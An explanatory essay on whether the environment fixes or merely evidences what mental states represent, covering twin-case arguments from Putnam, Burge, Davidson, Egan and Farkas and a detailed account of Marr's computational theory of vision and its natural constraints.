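# Does the environment fix what a mental state represents, or only help theorists find out?

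## Evidence about a content and facts that fix it

A mental representation is a state of a mind or brain that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Beliefs are the familiar example. Vision scientists also find representations at stages of seeing well before belief, and researchers who study artificial neural networks now describe patterns of activity inside a model in the same terms. To say what a state represents, these researchers usually look at the system's environment and at what tends to cause the state. Philosophers disagree about whether those outside facts only help theorists find out what the state represents or are part of what makes it represent that.

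Suppose someone looks at a white mug on a dark table. A group of cells in her visual system becomes active, and a vision scientist says that this activity represents an edge. The activity is the vehicle, which is the physical or computational state that carries the content. The content is what the state represents, here that there is an edge at a certain place. It gives the state accuracy conditions, so the state is inaccurate if there is no edge at that place. Vehicle and content are easy to mix up because people use the word "representation" for both, but only the vehicle lasts a fraction of a second and burns sugar.

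"Edge" is ambiguous. The scientist might mean the rim of the mug, which is distal (out in the world), or a sudden change of brightness in the image on the retina, which is proximal (at the sense organ). The philosopher Frances Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, points out that David Marr, who built the best-known computational theory of vision, called some of its basic elements "edges" but warned readers not to take them for the edges of objects. When a shadow falls across the tablecloth, there is a change of brightness but no rim, so a visual state is wrong about the shadow if it represents a rim and right if it represents a change of brightness.

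Inspecting the cells may not be enough to decide between these contents, so the scientist measures how often sudden changes in brightness coincide with object boundaries in the places where people live. If they nearly always do, she will probably settle on the distal content. The statistic is then her reason for attributing that content to the state, but it may or may not also have helped to give the state that content.

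### Malaria and sunburn

A patient with a fever tells a doctor about a recent trip to the tropics. The trip is good evidence of malaria, but only the parasite in the patient's blood makes the illness malaria. Someone who caught the parasite from a transfusion and never travelled would still have malaria, while a traveller who came home with influenza would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* observes that people generally think of diseases this way. They pick out a disease by its symptoms and assume that some underlying cause, such as a microorganism, makes it the disease it is, even before anyone has discovered that cause.

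The trip may also have caused the infection, but that is different from making it malaria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives a parallel case. Exposure to radiation can cause cancer, but having cancer is an internal physical state, and the same growth would be cancer even if it had a different history.

Whether a burn is a sunburn, by contrast, depends on what caused it. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Donald Davidson compared two people whose skins are in exactly the same condition. The sun burned one of them, and something else, perhaps a lamp, burned the other. Only the first has a sunburn. A skin doctor who examined both people with every available instrument, but could not ask about their history, could not tell which one had the sunburn, because their skins do not differ.

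A thought can depend for its identity on something outside the head and still be in the head. Some philosophers had inferred otherwise, and Davidson answered them with the example of sunburn, which is on the skin even though it counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* explains this in terms of individuation, which is settling what makes a state the type of state it is. A state's type can depend on outside things while the state itself is entirely inside the body. Neither side of the dispute about content therefore has to place the vehicle of a visual state outside the brain.

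Exposure to the sun is also evidence. A mother who knows her son spent the afternoon on the beach has good reason to call his red shoulders sunburn, much as the doctor had good reason to suspect malaria. If the sun did burn him, the same exposure is part of what makes the burn a sunburn.

On the evidential reading, facts about the environment help theorists choose among hypotheses about a mental state's content but don't help make the content what it is. On the constitutive reading, those facts are part of what gives the state its content. Nobody can consistently hold both readings of the same fact, because the evidential reading denies that the fact helps determine content. But a fact can both be evidence about content and help determine it, just as exposure to the sun is both evidence that a burn is sunburn and part of what makes it sunburn. Defenders of the constitutive reading therefore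 accept that the environment provides evidence about content. The dispute is over whether it ever helps determine content too.

The fact that a science relies on certain facts to make its discoveries does not settle whether those facts are part of what it discovers. Doctors rely on travel histories to diagnose some diseases, for example, but the travel is not part of the disease. The common argument that the environment must fix what visual states represent, because vision scientists rely so heavily on facts about it, is therefore much weaker than it looks.

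### Narrow and wide content

Philosophers usually state the dispute in terms of supervenience. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, so the arrangement of colours supervenes on the microphysical properties of the canvas. But the copy need not be by El Greco or sell for as much as his work. The word "can" in the definition matters because a difference in A must require a difference in B, not merely happen to occur with one.

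Individualism is the view that psychological states are individuated without essential reference to anything outside the subject. Tyler Burge, its best-known opponent, gave it its name. Many writers express it as a supervenience claim: psychological states supervene on the intrinsic physical states of the individual, where an intrinsic property is one that does not depend on the individual's surroundings. (A penny's shape is intrinsic; its being in somebody's pocket is not.)

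The corresponding terms for content are "narrow" and "wide". Physical duplicates always share narrow content, but their wide content can differ if their environments do. Externalism about content is the view that content depends partly on the subject's surroundings or history. Davidson made up the word "sunnishburn" for a condition just like sunburn, whether or not the sun was involved. A doctor can identify sunnishburn just by looking. Sunnishburn stands to sunburn roughly as narrow content stands to wide, although Davidson did not recommend introducing a similar notion for thoughts. He blamed the trouble there on a mistaken picture of thoughts as objects that the mind inspects.

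### Twin cases

A fairly direct way to separate the readings is to keep a system's insides the same, change its surroundings, and ask whether its content changes. A duplicate of the malaria patient, parasites included, who has never been anywhere with malaria still has the disease, but a duplicate of the burned skin that has never been in sunlight does not have sunburn. The insides have to stay the same because everyone agrees that surroundings affect minds by affecting brains, as when people see or learn something. Keeping them the same removes that causal influence and isolates the disputed kind of dependence.

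The most famous twin case comes from Hilary Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). On a planet called Twin Earth, the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the liquids apart, an Earthling called Oscar has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth. When Oscar uses the word "water" he refers to H2O, while his duplicate refers to XYZ. Putnam was writing about the meaning of words, but other philosophers soon extended the case to belief, arguing that Oscar's belief that water quenches thirst is true only if H2O quenches thirst, and his twin's belief is true only if XYZ does.

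The two Oscars in the example could not really be duplicates, because human bodies consist largely of water. Putnam's companion case, in which the planets exchange aluminium and molybdenum, avoids this problem.

Gabriel Segal, a defender of narrow content, raises a deeper doubt with concepts such as phlogiston, which people meant to apply to a real substance when there was none. The environment can't contribute to the content of such a concept in the way Putnam describes, yet people reasoned with it and acted on it. So perhaps the content that explains reasoning and action is narrow even where the substance exists. Robert Cummins objects to the use of thought experiments, and holds that finding out about the nature of belief takes empirical research. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, few philosophers by the early 21st century denied that most representational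 states depend on outside matters. That seems too strong, since in a 2009 PhilPapers poll, 51.1 per cent of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned toward externalism about mental content, 20 per cent endorsed internalism, and the rest gave some other answer.

Agreement about a twin case does not by itself show what fixes the content, because supervenience is only a pattern of variation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* records an early worry that it might only indicate that one thing determines another, without being that determination. Some instances are trivial. Being self-identical supervenes on being an antique, since no two things can differ in whether they are identical with themselves. So if the content stays the same in every twin case, it supervenes on the thinker's insides, but it takes a further argument to show that the insides make it what it is.

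Martin Davies suggested that the environment might help to constitute content even where no twin case can be built, because some outside feature might be necessarily connected with the subject's inner constitution. A subject without that feature would then no longer be a duplicate. Kirk Ludwig (1993), in *Externalism, Naturalism and Method*, replied that this is a mistake. He defines an internal property as one that a thing could have whatever else existed, so a property necessarily tied to the surroundings is not internal. The reply looks right as a point of logic, but it means that anyone who runs the test has to be strict about what counts as internal.

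Ludwig also found a gap in the inference from twin cases to the role of the environment. If two physical duplicates differ in content, their internal physical states do not settle what they think. But their surroundings might not settle it either, because physical facts might not fix mental ones at all. Duplicates could then differ in content for no environmental reason. A twin case therefore supports the constitutive reading only if the change of surroundings accounts for the change of content. Putnam's case at least suggests that explanation, since the liquid is the only thing he varied.

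### What fixes the content and what makes the state

Most writers have taken it for granted that if Oscar and his twin have beliefs with different contents, they are in different psychological states. These writers assume that a state has its content essentially, so a belief with a different content would be a different belief. Egan argues that this conflates the question of what fixes a state's content with the question of whether that content is what makes it the state it is.

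A thing's content can depend on its setting even when that content doesn't make it the type of thing it is. An example in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* (Egan 1991) illustrates this, though Egan devised it to rebut an argument of Jerry Fodor's about causal powers. A company builds two physically identical answering machines. One, for the singles market, greets callers with "I love you". The other, sold to the Isle of View Hotel, greets them with "Isle of View". The greetings sound the same but are different messages. A linguist will put the messages in different classes and an engineer will put the machines in the same class, both correctly.

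Each question has two answers, which makes four possible positions, and philosophers have held all of them. Burge holds that content is often wide and that it is part of a mental state's nature, so that the state would not be the same state without it. Segal thinks that ordinary content is already narrow. Fodor conceded that beliefs have wide contents but held that they have narrow ones as well, which he understood as functions from settings to wide contents. The two Oscars, for example, share a function that yields water-thoughts on Earth and XYZ-thoughts on Twin Earth. Cummins, as Egan reads him, does not suppose that computational states have their contents essentially, but he still concluded that a computational theory of cognition needs narrow content. Egan considers that conclusion a mistake, because she sees no computational reason for content to be narrow if it is not what makes the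 state the state it is.

| | Content makes the state what it is | Something else makes the state what it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Content is wide** | Burge: the twins differ in content, and so are in different states | Egan: the twins are in the same state, with different contents |
| **Content is narrow** | Segal, and Fodor for his narrow contents: the twins share a content, and so share a state | Cummins, on Egan's reading: the twins share a content, but share a state because they share a computation |

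People tend to overlook Egan's own position. She accepts that the contents theorists ascribe to perceptual states typically depend on the environment, but denies that the states themselves do. The remark that "the environment only guides the theorist" could therefore express either the evidential reading, if it is about contents, or individualism, if it is about states. Someone can accept individualism about states while holding that content is as wide as Burge supposes. Whether those in the right-hand column are committed to individualism depends on whether what they think fixes content lies wholly inside the system.

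Davidson would have objected to that column, because he thought it absurd to deny that mental events with different contents are different events. But he was talking about particular events, and Oscar and his twin are two people, so their mental events are distinct whatever their contents. Whether a science of the mind should count those events as the same type depends on how that science classifies its states.

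## How Marr's theory of vision uses facts about the world

Philosophers often argue about David Marr's theory of human vision when they debate how psychology classifies mental states. Marr developed the theory in the 1970s at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and most readers learned of it from his book *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982. Later research has superseded parts of the theory, but it is unusually explicit about where it relies on facts about the world.

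The main difficulty for any theory of vision is that the image on the retina is flat, and many different scenes could produce the same image. A round patch could come from a coin facing the viewer, a plate further away or an oval dish tilted at the right angle. George Berkeley gave the simplest example in 1709, as Egan recounts in the encyclopedia entry *Vision* (which shares its title with Marr's book). A point on a line of sight lands on the same spot on the retina however far away it is. Brightness is also ambiguous, since a grey patch may be white china in shadow or grey china in strong light. Marr listed four factors that determine the intensities in an image and are mixed together in it: the shapes of the surfaces, how much light they reflect, how the scene is lit and where the viewer stands.

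Edelman (2012), in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, calls this an ill-posed problem, meaning that it has more than one solution without further constraints. Marr looked for the further information in general facts about the environment, known as natural constraints, that a visual process could rely on.

### Levels and stages

Marr held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained with a supermarket cash register. The top level covers what the register computes and why. It adds prices because the rules of shopping call for addition. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not change if the goods are rearranged, or if they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Buying something and then returning it for a refund should come to zero. Marr argued that these rules define addition. An engineer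 who took the register apart could learn how it adds but would not find the rules, because they concern shops and customers.

The middle level covers how the register represents numbers and what algorithm it follows, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which might be gears or transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register with very different hardware.

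The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a theorist can be right about one and wrong about another. In their work on depth perception, for example, Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio concluded from experiments on human observers that the brain did not use their first algorithm. They devised another but kept their account of what the brain had to compute and why.

Marr called the top level the computational theory, and philosophers dispute whether it is about content. In *Marr on Computational-Level Theories*, Shagrir emphasises the level's "why" half, which explains why a particular computation suits a particular visual task. According to Shagrir, this explanation works by showing that relations among the representing cells are similar to mathematical relations among the things they represent.

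Marr also divided seeing into stages, each of which needs explaining at all three levels. Each stage produces a representation that the next one uses. When someone looks at a white mug on a dark table, seeing starts with an array of light intensities on her retina. The first stage produces the primal sketch, which records where the intensity changes and how those changes form edges, bars and blobs. The second produces the 2.5-D sketch, which records roughly how far away each visible patch of surface is and which way it slopes. This sketch is not fully three-dimensional because it leaves out whatever she cannot see from where she is, such as the back of the mug. The final stage produces the 3-D model, which describes the mug's shape relative to the mug's own axis, so the description stays the same when she walks round the table.

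Egan explains that the viewer's knowledge about mugs cannot influence this process until the 2.5-D sketch is complete. The early stages must therefore rely on facts that hold for nearly everything people look at.

### Finding a change of brightness

Suppose a row of receptors lies across the image of the boundary between the table and the mug, and registers intensities of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. Subtracting each number from the next gives the first differences, which measure how fast the intensity changes along the row. Doing the same to the first differences gives the second differences, which measure how fast that rate changes.

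| | Original row | After blurring |
|---|---|---|
| **Intensities** | 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 | 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50 |
| **First differences** | 0, 0, 40, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 20, 10, 0 |
| **Second differences** | 0, 40, −40, 0 | 10, 10, −10, −10 |

In the original row, the first differences peak where the table meets the mug, and the second differences change from positive to negative there. Marr called a change of sign like this a zero-crossing. He thought the visual system begins to build the primal sketch by finding zero-crossings.

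Before looking for them, it has to blur the image. Natural images contain changes at many scales, from the weave of a tablecloth to the soft border of a shadow, and no single filter detects all of them well. The right-hand column shows a crude blur, which replaces each intensity with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour (assuming the row continues at 10 on the left and 50 on the right). The step becomes gentler, but the sign still changes in the same place. In *Theory of Edge Detection* (1980), Marr and Ellen Hildreth proposed blurring with a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve from statistics. Its width, σ, sets the scale. A wide Gaussian smooths away the weave and leaves the shadow, while a narrow one preserves both.

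Since an image has two dimensions, Marr and Hildreth replaced the second difference with the Laplacian. For an image with intensity I at each point (x, y), this adds the second rate of change in the horizontal direction to the second rate of change in the vertical direction:

∇²I = ∂²I/∂x² + ∂²I/∂y²

The sum is the same whichever way the axes point, so one filter can serve for edges at every orientation. The blur and the Laplacian combine into a single filter, whose value at a distance r from its centre is

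∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴)(1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²)

This gives a central disc of one sign and a surrounding ring of the other. Many retinal cells have a similar layout. Light at the centre excites them and light in the ring inhibits them, or the other way round. Marr suggested that a cell further along could detect a zero-crossing by firing only when two neighbouring cells of opposite kinds were both active.

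As Marr and Hildreth acknowledged, the Laplacian can put an edge slightly in the wrong place if the intensity varies very unevenly along it. A more basic limitation is that the arithmetic does not show what caused the change in intensity. The same six numbers could come from one side of a dark crack, the border of a shadow or a line where dark paint meets light paint. Marr was therefore cautious about the word "edge". "We have no right to call these edges," he wrote of zero-crossings, unless we can say what gives us that right.

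### Three natural constraints

Most things that change the brightness of an image, such as creases, scratches, shadows and the boundaries of objects, are in a definite place rather than spread across the scene and added together like waves. Marr and Hildreth called this the constraint of spatial localization, and it was one of their reasons for using a Gaussian to blur the image. It meant that each point in the blurred image should be an average of nearby points. They also wanted the blur to restrict the range of scales. This conflicts with keeping the average local, and the Gaussian is the best compromise between the two aims.

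The constraint also helps to combine the results of filters of different sizes. Mathematically, a zero-crossing from a narrow filter need have nothing to do with one from a wide filter. But if both filters respond to something local, their zero-crossings should coincide. Marr therefore proposed that when zero-crossings from filters of neighbouring sizes have the same position and orientation, they have a single physical cause. This assumption doesn't identify the cause, which could be a crack, a shadow or a change of pigment. It can also fail, for example when a shadow falls exactly along a painted line.

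A well-known portrait of Abraham Lincoln made of large square blocks is some evidence that human vision works this way. People usually see only the blocks unless they squint. According to Marr, the wide filters respond to the face all the time, but the finer zero-crossings account for whatever the wide filters detect. When Leon Harmon and Bela Julesz removed the middle range of detail from the portrait, the coarse and fine zero-crossings no longer matched, and people saw Lincoln behind a visible grid.

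Seeing depth with two eyes raises a different problem. Each eye views the mug from a different position, so the image of a speck on the mug falls in slightly different places on the two retinas. This difference, called disparity, indicates how far away the speck is, but only if the visual system has correctly matched the speck's two images. Suppose each eye sees a row of four identical dots. Any dot in the left eye's image could match any dot in the right eye's, which makes sixteen possible matches, only four of them correct.

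Marr and Poggio relied on two facts about physical surfaces. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so an item in one image should match at most one item in the other. This uniqueness constraint rules out giving one speck two depths. Matter also holds together in objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth, so disparity should vary smoothly almost everywhere. This continuity constraint rules out interpretations in which neighbouring dots lie at unrelated depths.

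To show that the constraints were strong enough, Marr considered a white surface with black dots scattered at random. If dots fill a fraction v of the positions in each image, a fraction v of the positions will contain matching dots at the correct disparity. At a wrong disparity, dots match only by chance, so the fraction is v². When v is one tenth, a hundred positions yield about ten matches at the correct disparity and one at a wrong disparity. Over a large enough area, this difference makes the correct depth clear.

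A theorist can easily choose the wrong physical fact. Marr complained that a rival algorithm in effect allowed only one surface in each direction from the viewer, but someone looking into a shallow lake can see both the surface of the water and the bottom. Marr's uniqueness constraint sounds much like the rival's assumption, but it required only that each visible speck be on either the water's surface or the bottom.

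In Marr and Poggio's first algorithm, the constraints took the form of connections in a network. Units for competing matches along the same line of sight inhibited one another, and units for neighbouring matches at the same depth excited one another. No unit represented the fact that matter is cohesive, but the connections produced good results in a world where matter is cohesive. Edelman notes that assumptions like these, which had seemed ad hoc, later turned out to correspond to a standard mathematical device for solving ill-posed problems.

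The rigidity constraint helps people see the shapes of moving things. Shimon Ullman, Marr's student and colleague, proved that three distinct orthographic views of four non-coplanar points on a rigid object are enough to determine the points' positions in three dimensions and how the object has turned. An orthographic view projects the points along parallel lines, roughly as a camera does from far away, and points are non-coplanar if no flat plane contains them all. The one remaining ambiguity is that the result could be a mirror image with near and far reversed. The theorem also assumes that the viewer has already matched the points in each view with those in the next.

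Marr gave a rough argument that three views of four points are enough. He fixed one point at the origin in every view. The other three points have three unknown coordinates each, and the rotations from the first view to the second and to the third have three unknowns each, which makes fifteen. Each view supplies six measurements, two for each of the three points, so two views supply only twelve, while three supply eighteen. This makes the theorem plausible but does not prove it, because some of the measurements might have been redundant. *A method of obtaining the relative positions of 4 points* (Longuet-Higgins, 1991) extended the approach to perspective views, in which nearer things look larger.

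The theorem applies only to rigid objects. Because it is mathematics, it would still be true in a world where nothing was rigid, but it would be of little use there. Ullman therefore added the assumption that when a set of moving points has a unique interpretation as a rigid body, a rigid body produced it. This rules out endless other interpretations in which the points move independently and just happen to look like a turning solid. The three surplus measurements provide a check, since points on a changing shape will almost never fit a rigid interpretation by accident.

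Human vision probably doesn't solve Ullman's equations directly. Marr pointed out that this method would fail if the measurements were slightly inaccurate or the object slightly flexible. Ullman later proposed a scheme that builds up the shape gradually. In experiments prompted partly by this scheme, Hildreth, Grzywacz and colleagues found that people could judge the relative depths of moving points despite noise in the images, and that their accuracy improved over time before levelling off. People can also see depth in some displays with fewer points or views than the theorem requires, which suggests they rely on other regularities besides rigidity.

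### From silhouettes to generalized cones

If someone turns a bent wire behind a screen, people watching its shadow immediately see the wire's shape in three dimensions. They do not see a solid object's shape from its moving shadow. Marr explained that as the wire turns, each point in its shadow comes from the same bit of wire, while the outline of a turning solid object comes from different parts of its surface. Ullman's method needs to follow the same points from one view to the next, so it cannot work on the outline.

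Yet people see definite shapes even in still silhouettes. Marr was struck by Picasso's *Rites of Spring*, in which the figures are silhouettes. Countless strange objects could produce the same outlines, including some with spikes that happen to line up, but nobody sees those. He concluded that the visual system must use some general assumptions about outlines, and he proposed three:

1. Each point on the outline comes from just one point on the object's surface.
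2. Points close together on the outline come from points close together on the surface.
3. The points on the surface that produce the outline all lie in a single plane.

Marr stated a theorem connecting these assumptions with generalized cones. A generalized cone is the surface produced by moving a cross-section along an axis, where the cross-section can change size but not shape. A pyramid is a generalized cone, and snakes and tree trunks roughly are too. A horse consists of about eight, counting its legs, head, neck, body and tail. If a smooth surface satisfies the three assumptions from all distant viewpoints in some plane, then it is a generalized cone, and any generalized cone satisfies them.

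Marr inferred that human vision probably represents three-dimensional shapes using generalized cones. *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision* (Francescotti 1991) presents this as a case where facts about how people see their surroundings guide a theorist's account of what a representation is about. The theorem is only about geometry, so Marr also needed the premise that people interpret outlines in accordance with the three assumptions. Some of the evidence for this premise comes from cases where the assumptions are false. When a corner of a cube points towards the viewer, the points that produce its outline do not lie in one plane, yet the outline on its own looks like a flat hexagon.

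The conclusion is now doubtful. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of Marr's book, Ullman wrote that later studies had challenged the central role of such 3-D models in recognition, and that computer vision researchers had turned to descriptions of how objects look from different angles. He thought human vision probably uses both. But the argument is still a good example of how a theorist can get from facts about viewing to a hypothesis about content.

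### Four jobs for environmental facts

Francescotti finds references to the environment in three parts of Marr's theory: the questions it is meant to answer, the constraints, and the descriptions of what states represent. These references serve four purposes, because those in the constraints serve two. They explain why it is reasonable to rely on a constraint and, separately, why relying on it works.

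Marr's theory uses facts about the world partly to define what a visual system has to do. A housefly has to land and to intercept other flies, and Marr described how its visual system helps it do both. The fly lands when the image in front of it expands fast enough, and it turns to follow small moving patches in a way suited to chasing another fly a few inches away. It therefore wastes some energy chasing falling leaves. A theorist who knew nothing about how flies live would have trouble saying what these mechanisms were for.

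Marr thought the main task of human vision was to describe the shapes and positions of things. He was influenced by Elizabeth Warrington's patients with damage to the left parietal lobe, who often could not name an object or say what it was for but could show that they understood its shape. Edelman doubts that this is the right task. He argues that a complete three-dimensional replica of a scene would still need interpreting, and that an animal needs vision to provide information about what it can do.

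Environmental facts can also justify a constraint. Many assumptions would reduce the number of possible solutions, but most would give the wrong answer. Theorists have a reason to choose rigidity because most objects are roughly rigid, just as the lake example gives them a reason to reject the rule of one surface in each direction.

A third use of facts about the world is to suggest what a state represents. Facts about outlines led Marr to propose that the visual system represents generalized cones. Figures on how often changes in brightness coincide with object boundaries have the same use.

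Finally, environmental facts explain why a visual process succeeds. *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory* (Morton 1993) argues that a computational theory has to describe the conditions in which a computation gives true results, and the features of the environment that make those conditions likely. For structure from motion, the condition is that the object is rigid, and the environmental feature is that most objects are. Egan's example is a mass of jelly moving through space. A process that relies on rigidity will probably get the jelly's shape wrong, although other processes that use shading or disparity may correct the mistake. If the process does get the shape wrong, the fact that most objects are rigid still justifies the rigidity constraint, but it has no successful result to explain.

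## The argument that the environment fixes visual content

Tyler Burge drew a much stronger conclusion from Marr's reliance on the environment. In "Individualism and Psychology" (1986), he argued that facts about the world both explain why visual processes succeed and help determine what visual states represent. On his view, the visual states of two physical duplicates in different worlds could represent different things.

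Burge had already made a similar case about beliefs. Egan retells Burge's example of Burt, who believes he has arthritis in his thigh because he doesn't know that arthritis affects only the joints. Burt has a duplicate in a community where people also use the word "arthritis" for a disease of the long bones of the leg. According to Burge, only Burt has a belief about arthritis.

This example depends on the words people use to report beliefs, which may be a poor guide to how psychology classifies mental states. The philosopher Brian Loar imagined a diary with the entry "No swimming today; the water is too rough." A reader who does not know whether the diarist lived on Earth or Twin Earth can still explain why she stayed on the beach. Marr's theory gave Burge a case that did not rest on everyday reports, because it is a scientific theory with its own way of classifying states.

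### The seven steps

Burge's argument about vision runs as follows:

1. Marr's theory attributes contents to visual states.
2. The physical things and conditions that normally cause those states, and to which the states normally apply, individuate their contents.
3. So if those conditions were regularly different, the contents would be different.
4. We can conceive of different conditions, perhaps with different laws of optics, that regularly cause the same physical events in a person's eyes and nervous system.
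5. In that case the person's visual states would have different contents, although her whole physical history, at least up to a certain time, might be the same.
6. The theory individuates some visual states by their contents.
7. So individualism is false for the theory of vision.

Burge thought the first step was evident, because Marr describes what the visual system does in terms of what it represents. Egan rejects this step, arguing that such descriptions may not belong to the theory itself. But some of Burge's other critics accept it. *Content, Computation and Externalism* lists Segal and Morton, along with Burge's allies, among those who think Marr's theory attributes content.

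Burge relied on examples from Marr's work for the claim about normal causes in step 2, such as the choice of basic elements for the primal sketch. The visual system could record any number of features of the retinal image. Morton explains in *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success* that Marr looked for features, such as the density and orientation of similar marks, that reliably indicate the layout of surfaces. Only a study of the actual environment can reveal which features do this.

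Steps 3 to 5 apply the claim about normal causes to a twin case, but they are only about contents, and the conclusion is about states. Someone could agree that the duplicates' states have different contents and still deny, as Egan does, that they are different types of state. Burge therefore needs step 6, which he called unproblematic. According to *Content, Computation and Externalism*, most philosophers deny that computational theories individuate states by their contents.

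The gap between steps 2 and 3 is more serious. Marr's examples show that he had to consider what normally causes a visual state to work out what it represents. But step 3 follows only if those causes help to fix what the state represents, and Marr could have used them purely as evidence, as a doctor uses a patient's travel history.

### Why success matters

Burge tried to fill this gap by considering what theories of vision are for. In a 2014 interview with Muñoz-Suárez, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*, he said that vision science explains how people perceive the world accurately and under what conditions they fall into illusions. In his 1986 paper, he held that Marr's way of classifying visual states assumes that people have adapted to their environment well enough to get accurate information from it under normal conditions.

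Suppose a woman has a visual state that normally occurs when she looks at the rim of a mug, and that represents a rim. Her duplicate does equally well in a world where something else normally produces the same state. If the duplicate's state also represented a rim, it would nearly always be wrong, so a theorist can explain her success only by attributing a content that is normally true in her world. On this view, the environment helps to fix content because vision scientists classify visual states by what they represent correctly, and correct representation requires a match with the world.

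Both women would also be right if their states shared a broader content that covered rims as well as whatever the duplicate sees. That both are right is therefore a reason not to say that both represent rims, but it doesn't show that their contents differ.

Morton accepts that Marr needs the environment to explain success, but thinks Burge leaves out the half of Marr's theory that is meant to explain how the visual system processes information. Marr admired the psychologist James Gibson for asking how people get constant perceptions from constantly changing sensations, but complained that Gibson had overlooked how complicated it is to detect the relevant patterns in light. The rules for matching dots between the two eyes, for example, work the same way whether or not the resulting depths are correct. This is a good point about the mechanism, but Burge could accept it, because his claim is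 about what the states represent.

Morton also argues that a state's content must stay the same when its normal cause is absent, since otherwise people could never misperceive anything. That is true, but it does not follow that the content would stay the same if the normal cause were different. On Burge's view, a state normally caused by shadows still represents a shadow when a crack occasionally causes it.

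### Local causes and distant facts

Fodor thought that classifying mental states by wide content would make it a mystery how they cause anything. The environment can affect a person's mind only by affecting her body. If two bodies are exactly alike, he argued, their mental states have the same causal powers, and a science should put them in the same class. To show how silly the alternative could be, he called every particle in the universe an H-particle when a certain coin was heads up and a T-particle when it was tails up. He could then change the type of every particle by turning over the coin, but no physicist would have any use for the distinction.

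Burge had already distinguished what causes a state from what individuates it. "Causation is local," he wrote. The duplicates' surroundings affect their brains only by stimulating their bodies, and that stimulation is the same for both. But the type of state they are in can depend on facts that don't affect the stimulation, just as whether a burn is sunburn depends on more than the condition of the skin.

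Egan agrees with Burge here, although she rejects his conclusion about Marr. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by their origins, and biologists would not count newly evolved animals with different ancestors as pterodactyls, however similar they were. She thinks the problem with H-particles is that they don't help to explain anything. By that standard, Burge has to show that wide contents help to explain something, and his case rests on their role in explaining successful perception.

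### Cracks and shadows

Burge presents his best-known visual twin case in two 1986 papers, one on psychology and the other titled "Cartesian Error and the Objectivity of Perception". Farkas (2003) retells the version in the second paper in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?* and calls its main character Sebastian.

Sebastian often sees small shadows on a surface. Cracks of a similar size look the same to him, and he sometimes takes a crack for a shadow. He has no tendency to distinguish the two in any other way, such as by touch. His duplicate lives in a world where peculiar optical effects make all such shadows invisible. Whenever Sebastian sees a shadow, his duplicate sees a crack that stimulates his eyes in the same way.

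According to Burge, Sebastian's state represents a shadow and his duplicate's represents a crack, because that is what each of them normally interacts with. If both look at a crack, Sebastian is wrong and his duplicate is right, even though their brains are doing the same thing. The two experiences might even feel exactly alike. Burge said in the interview with Muñoz-Suárez that how an experience feels depends mainly on the brain, but what someone perceives a thing as depends mainly on patterns of causal relations to the environment.

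Farkas identifies three premises behind this verdict. The first is that perceptual experience is about things that exist independently of the mind. The second is that people have perceptual states that represent those things as particular kinds of thing, such as shadows, and not just as whatever causes the experience. The third is that some perceptual states get their contents partly from how they interact with the things they represent.

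Burge needs this last premise to mean that Sebastian's duplicate, whose state never has anything to do with shadows, cannot be in a state that represents a shadow. The weaker claim that people learn from what they come across is easy to accept, but it isn't enough. Europeans had no concept of a platypus until they went to Australia, and that doesn't show that nobody could have the concept in a world without platypuses.

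Farkas thinks Burge gets the case wrong. Most people who took a dark line for a shadow would change their minds if they could fit a fingernail into it. But Sebastian would not check. If he did, he and his duplicate would feel different things and stop being duplicates. So the condition that keeps the two men alike also makes it doubtful that either has our concept of a shadow or a crack.

Farkas supports this with an example about depth. Suppose a woman has seen only cracks less than half a centimetre deep, and her duplicate has seen only deeper ones. Neither can reliably tell the difference, and neither cares. The difference might matter to somebody inspecting the paintwork, but it would be odd to conclude that the first woman's concept applies only to shallow cracks. All the cracks she has seen might also have been old or cold, but that wouldn't limit her concept to old or cold cracks.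 Farkas accuses Burge of relying on the principle that content depends on "whatever happens to be there". She thinks Sebastian and his duplicate share a concept that covers both cracks and shadows. Segal had already reached this conclusion and called the shared concept "crackdow".

Farkas's objection works better against concepts than against the early stages of vision. What Sebastian would say after touching the wall is relevant to what he means by a word, but it may not settle what a state in his visual system represents. But the problem about depth also arises for visual states. If a state's normal causes have all been shallow cracks, they can't by themselves explain why it represents cracks and not just shallow cracks, so something else must be part of the explanation.

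### Kitcher and Davies

In 1988, Patricia Kitcher also used Marr's theory to argue that psychologists must refer to the environment. She was opposing a rule that Putnam had called methodological solipsism, under which psychologists should not classify a mental state in a way that presupposes the existence of anyone or anything except the person who is in it. Fodor had defended a version of the rule on which psychologists explain behaviour by the formal features of internal representations and ignore what those representations mean. Kitcher argued that Marr breaks the rule twice, because he refers to the environment both when he describes what the visual system represents and when he describes the constraints it uses.

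Morton replied that she had confused explaining why a visual mechanism succeeds with describing the mechanism. His reply seems right about the constraints, since a process that relies on objects being rigid operates the same way when the object is made of jelly. It is less convincing about the representations, because Morton grants that their content depends on the structure of the physical environment.

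In *Individualism and perceptual content* (1991), Davies described a twin case involving parts of creatures. A component of the visual system called the visex uses the disparity between the two eyes' images to represent the surface structure of objects. In another creature, perhaps an imaginary one, a physically identical component called the audex represents properties of sounds. A surgeon could swap the two without changing how either creature behaved.

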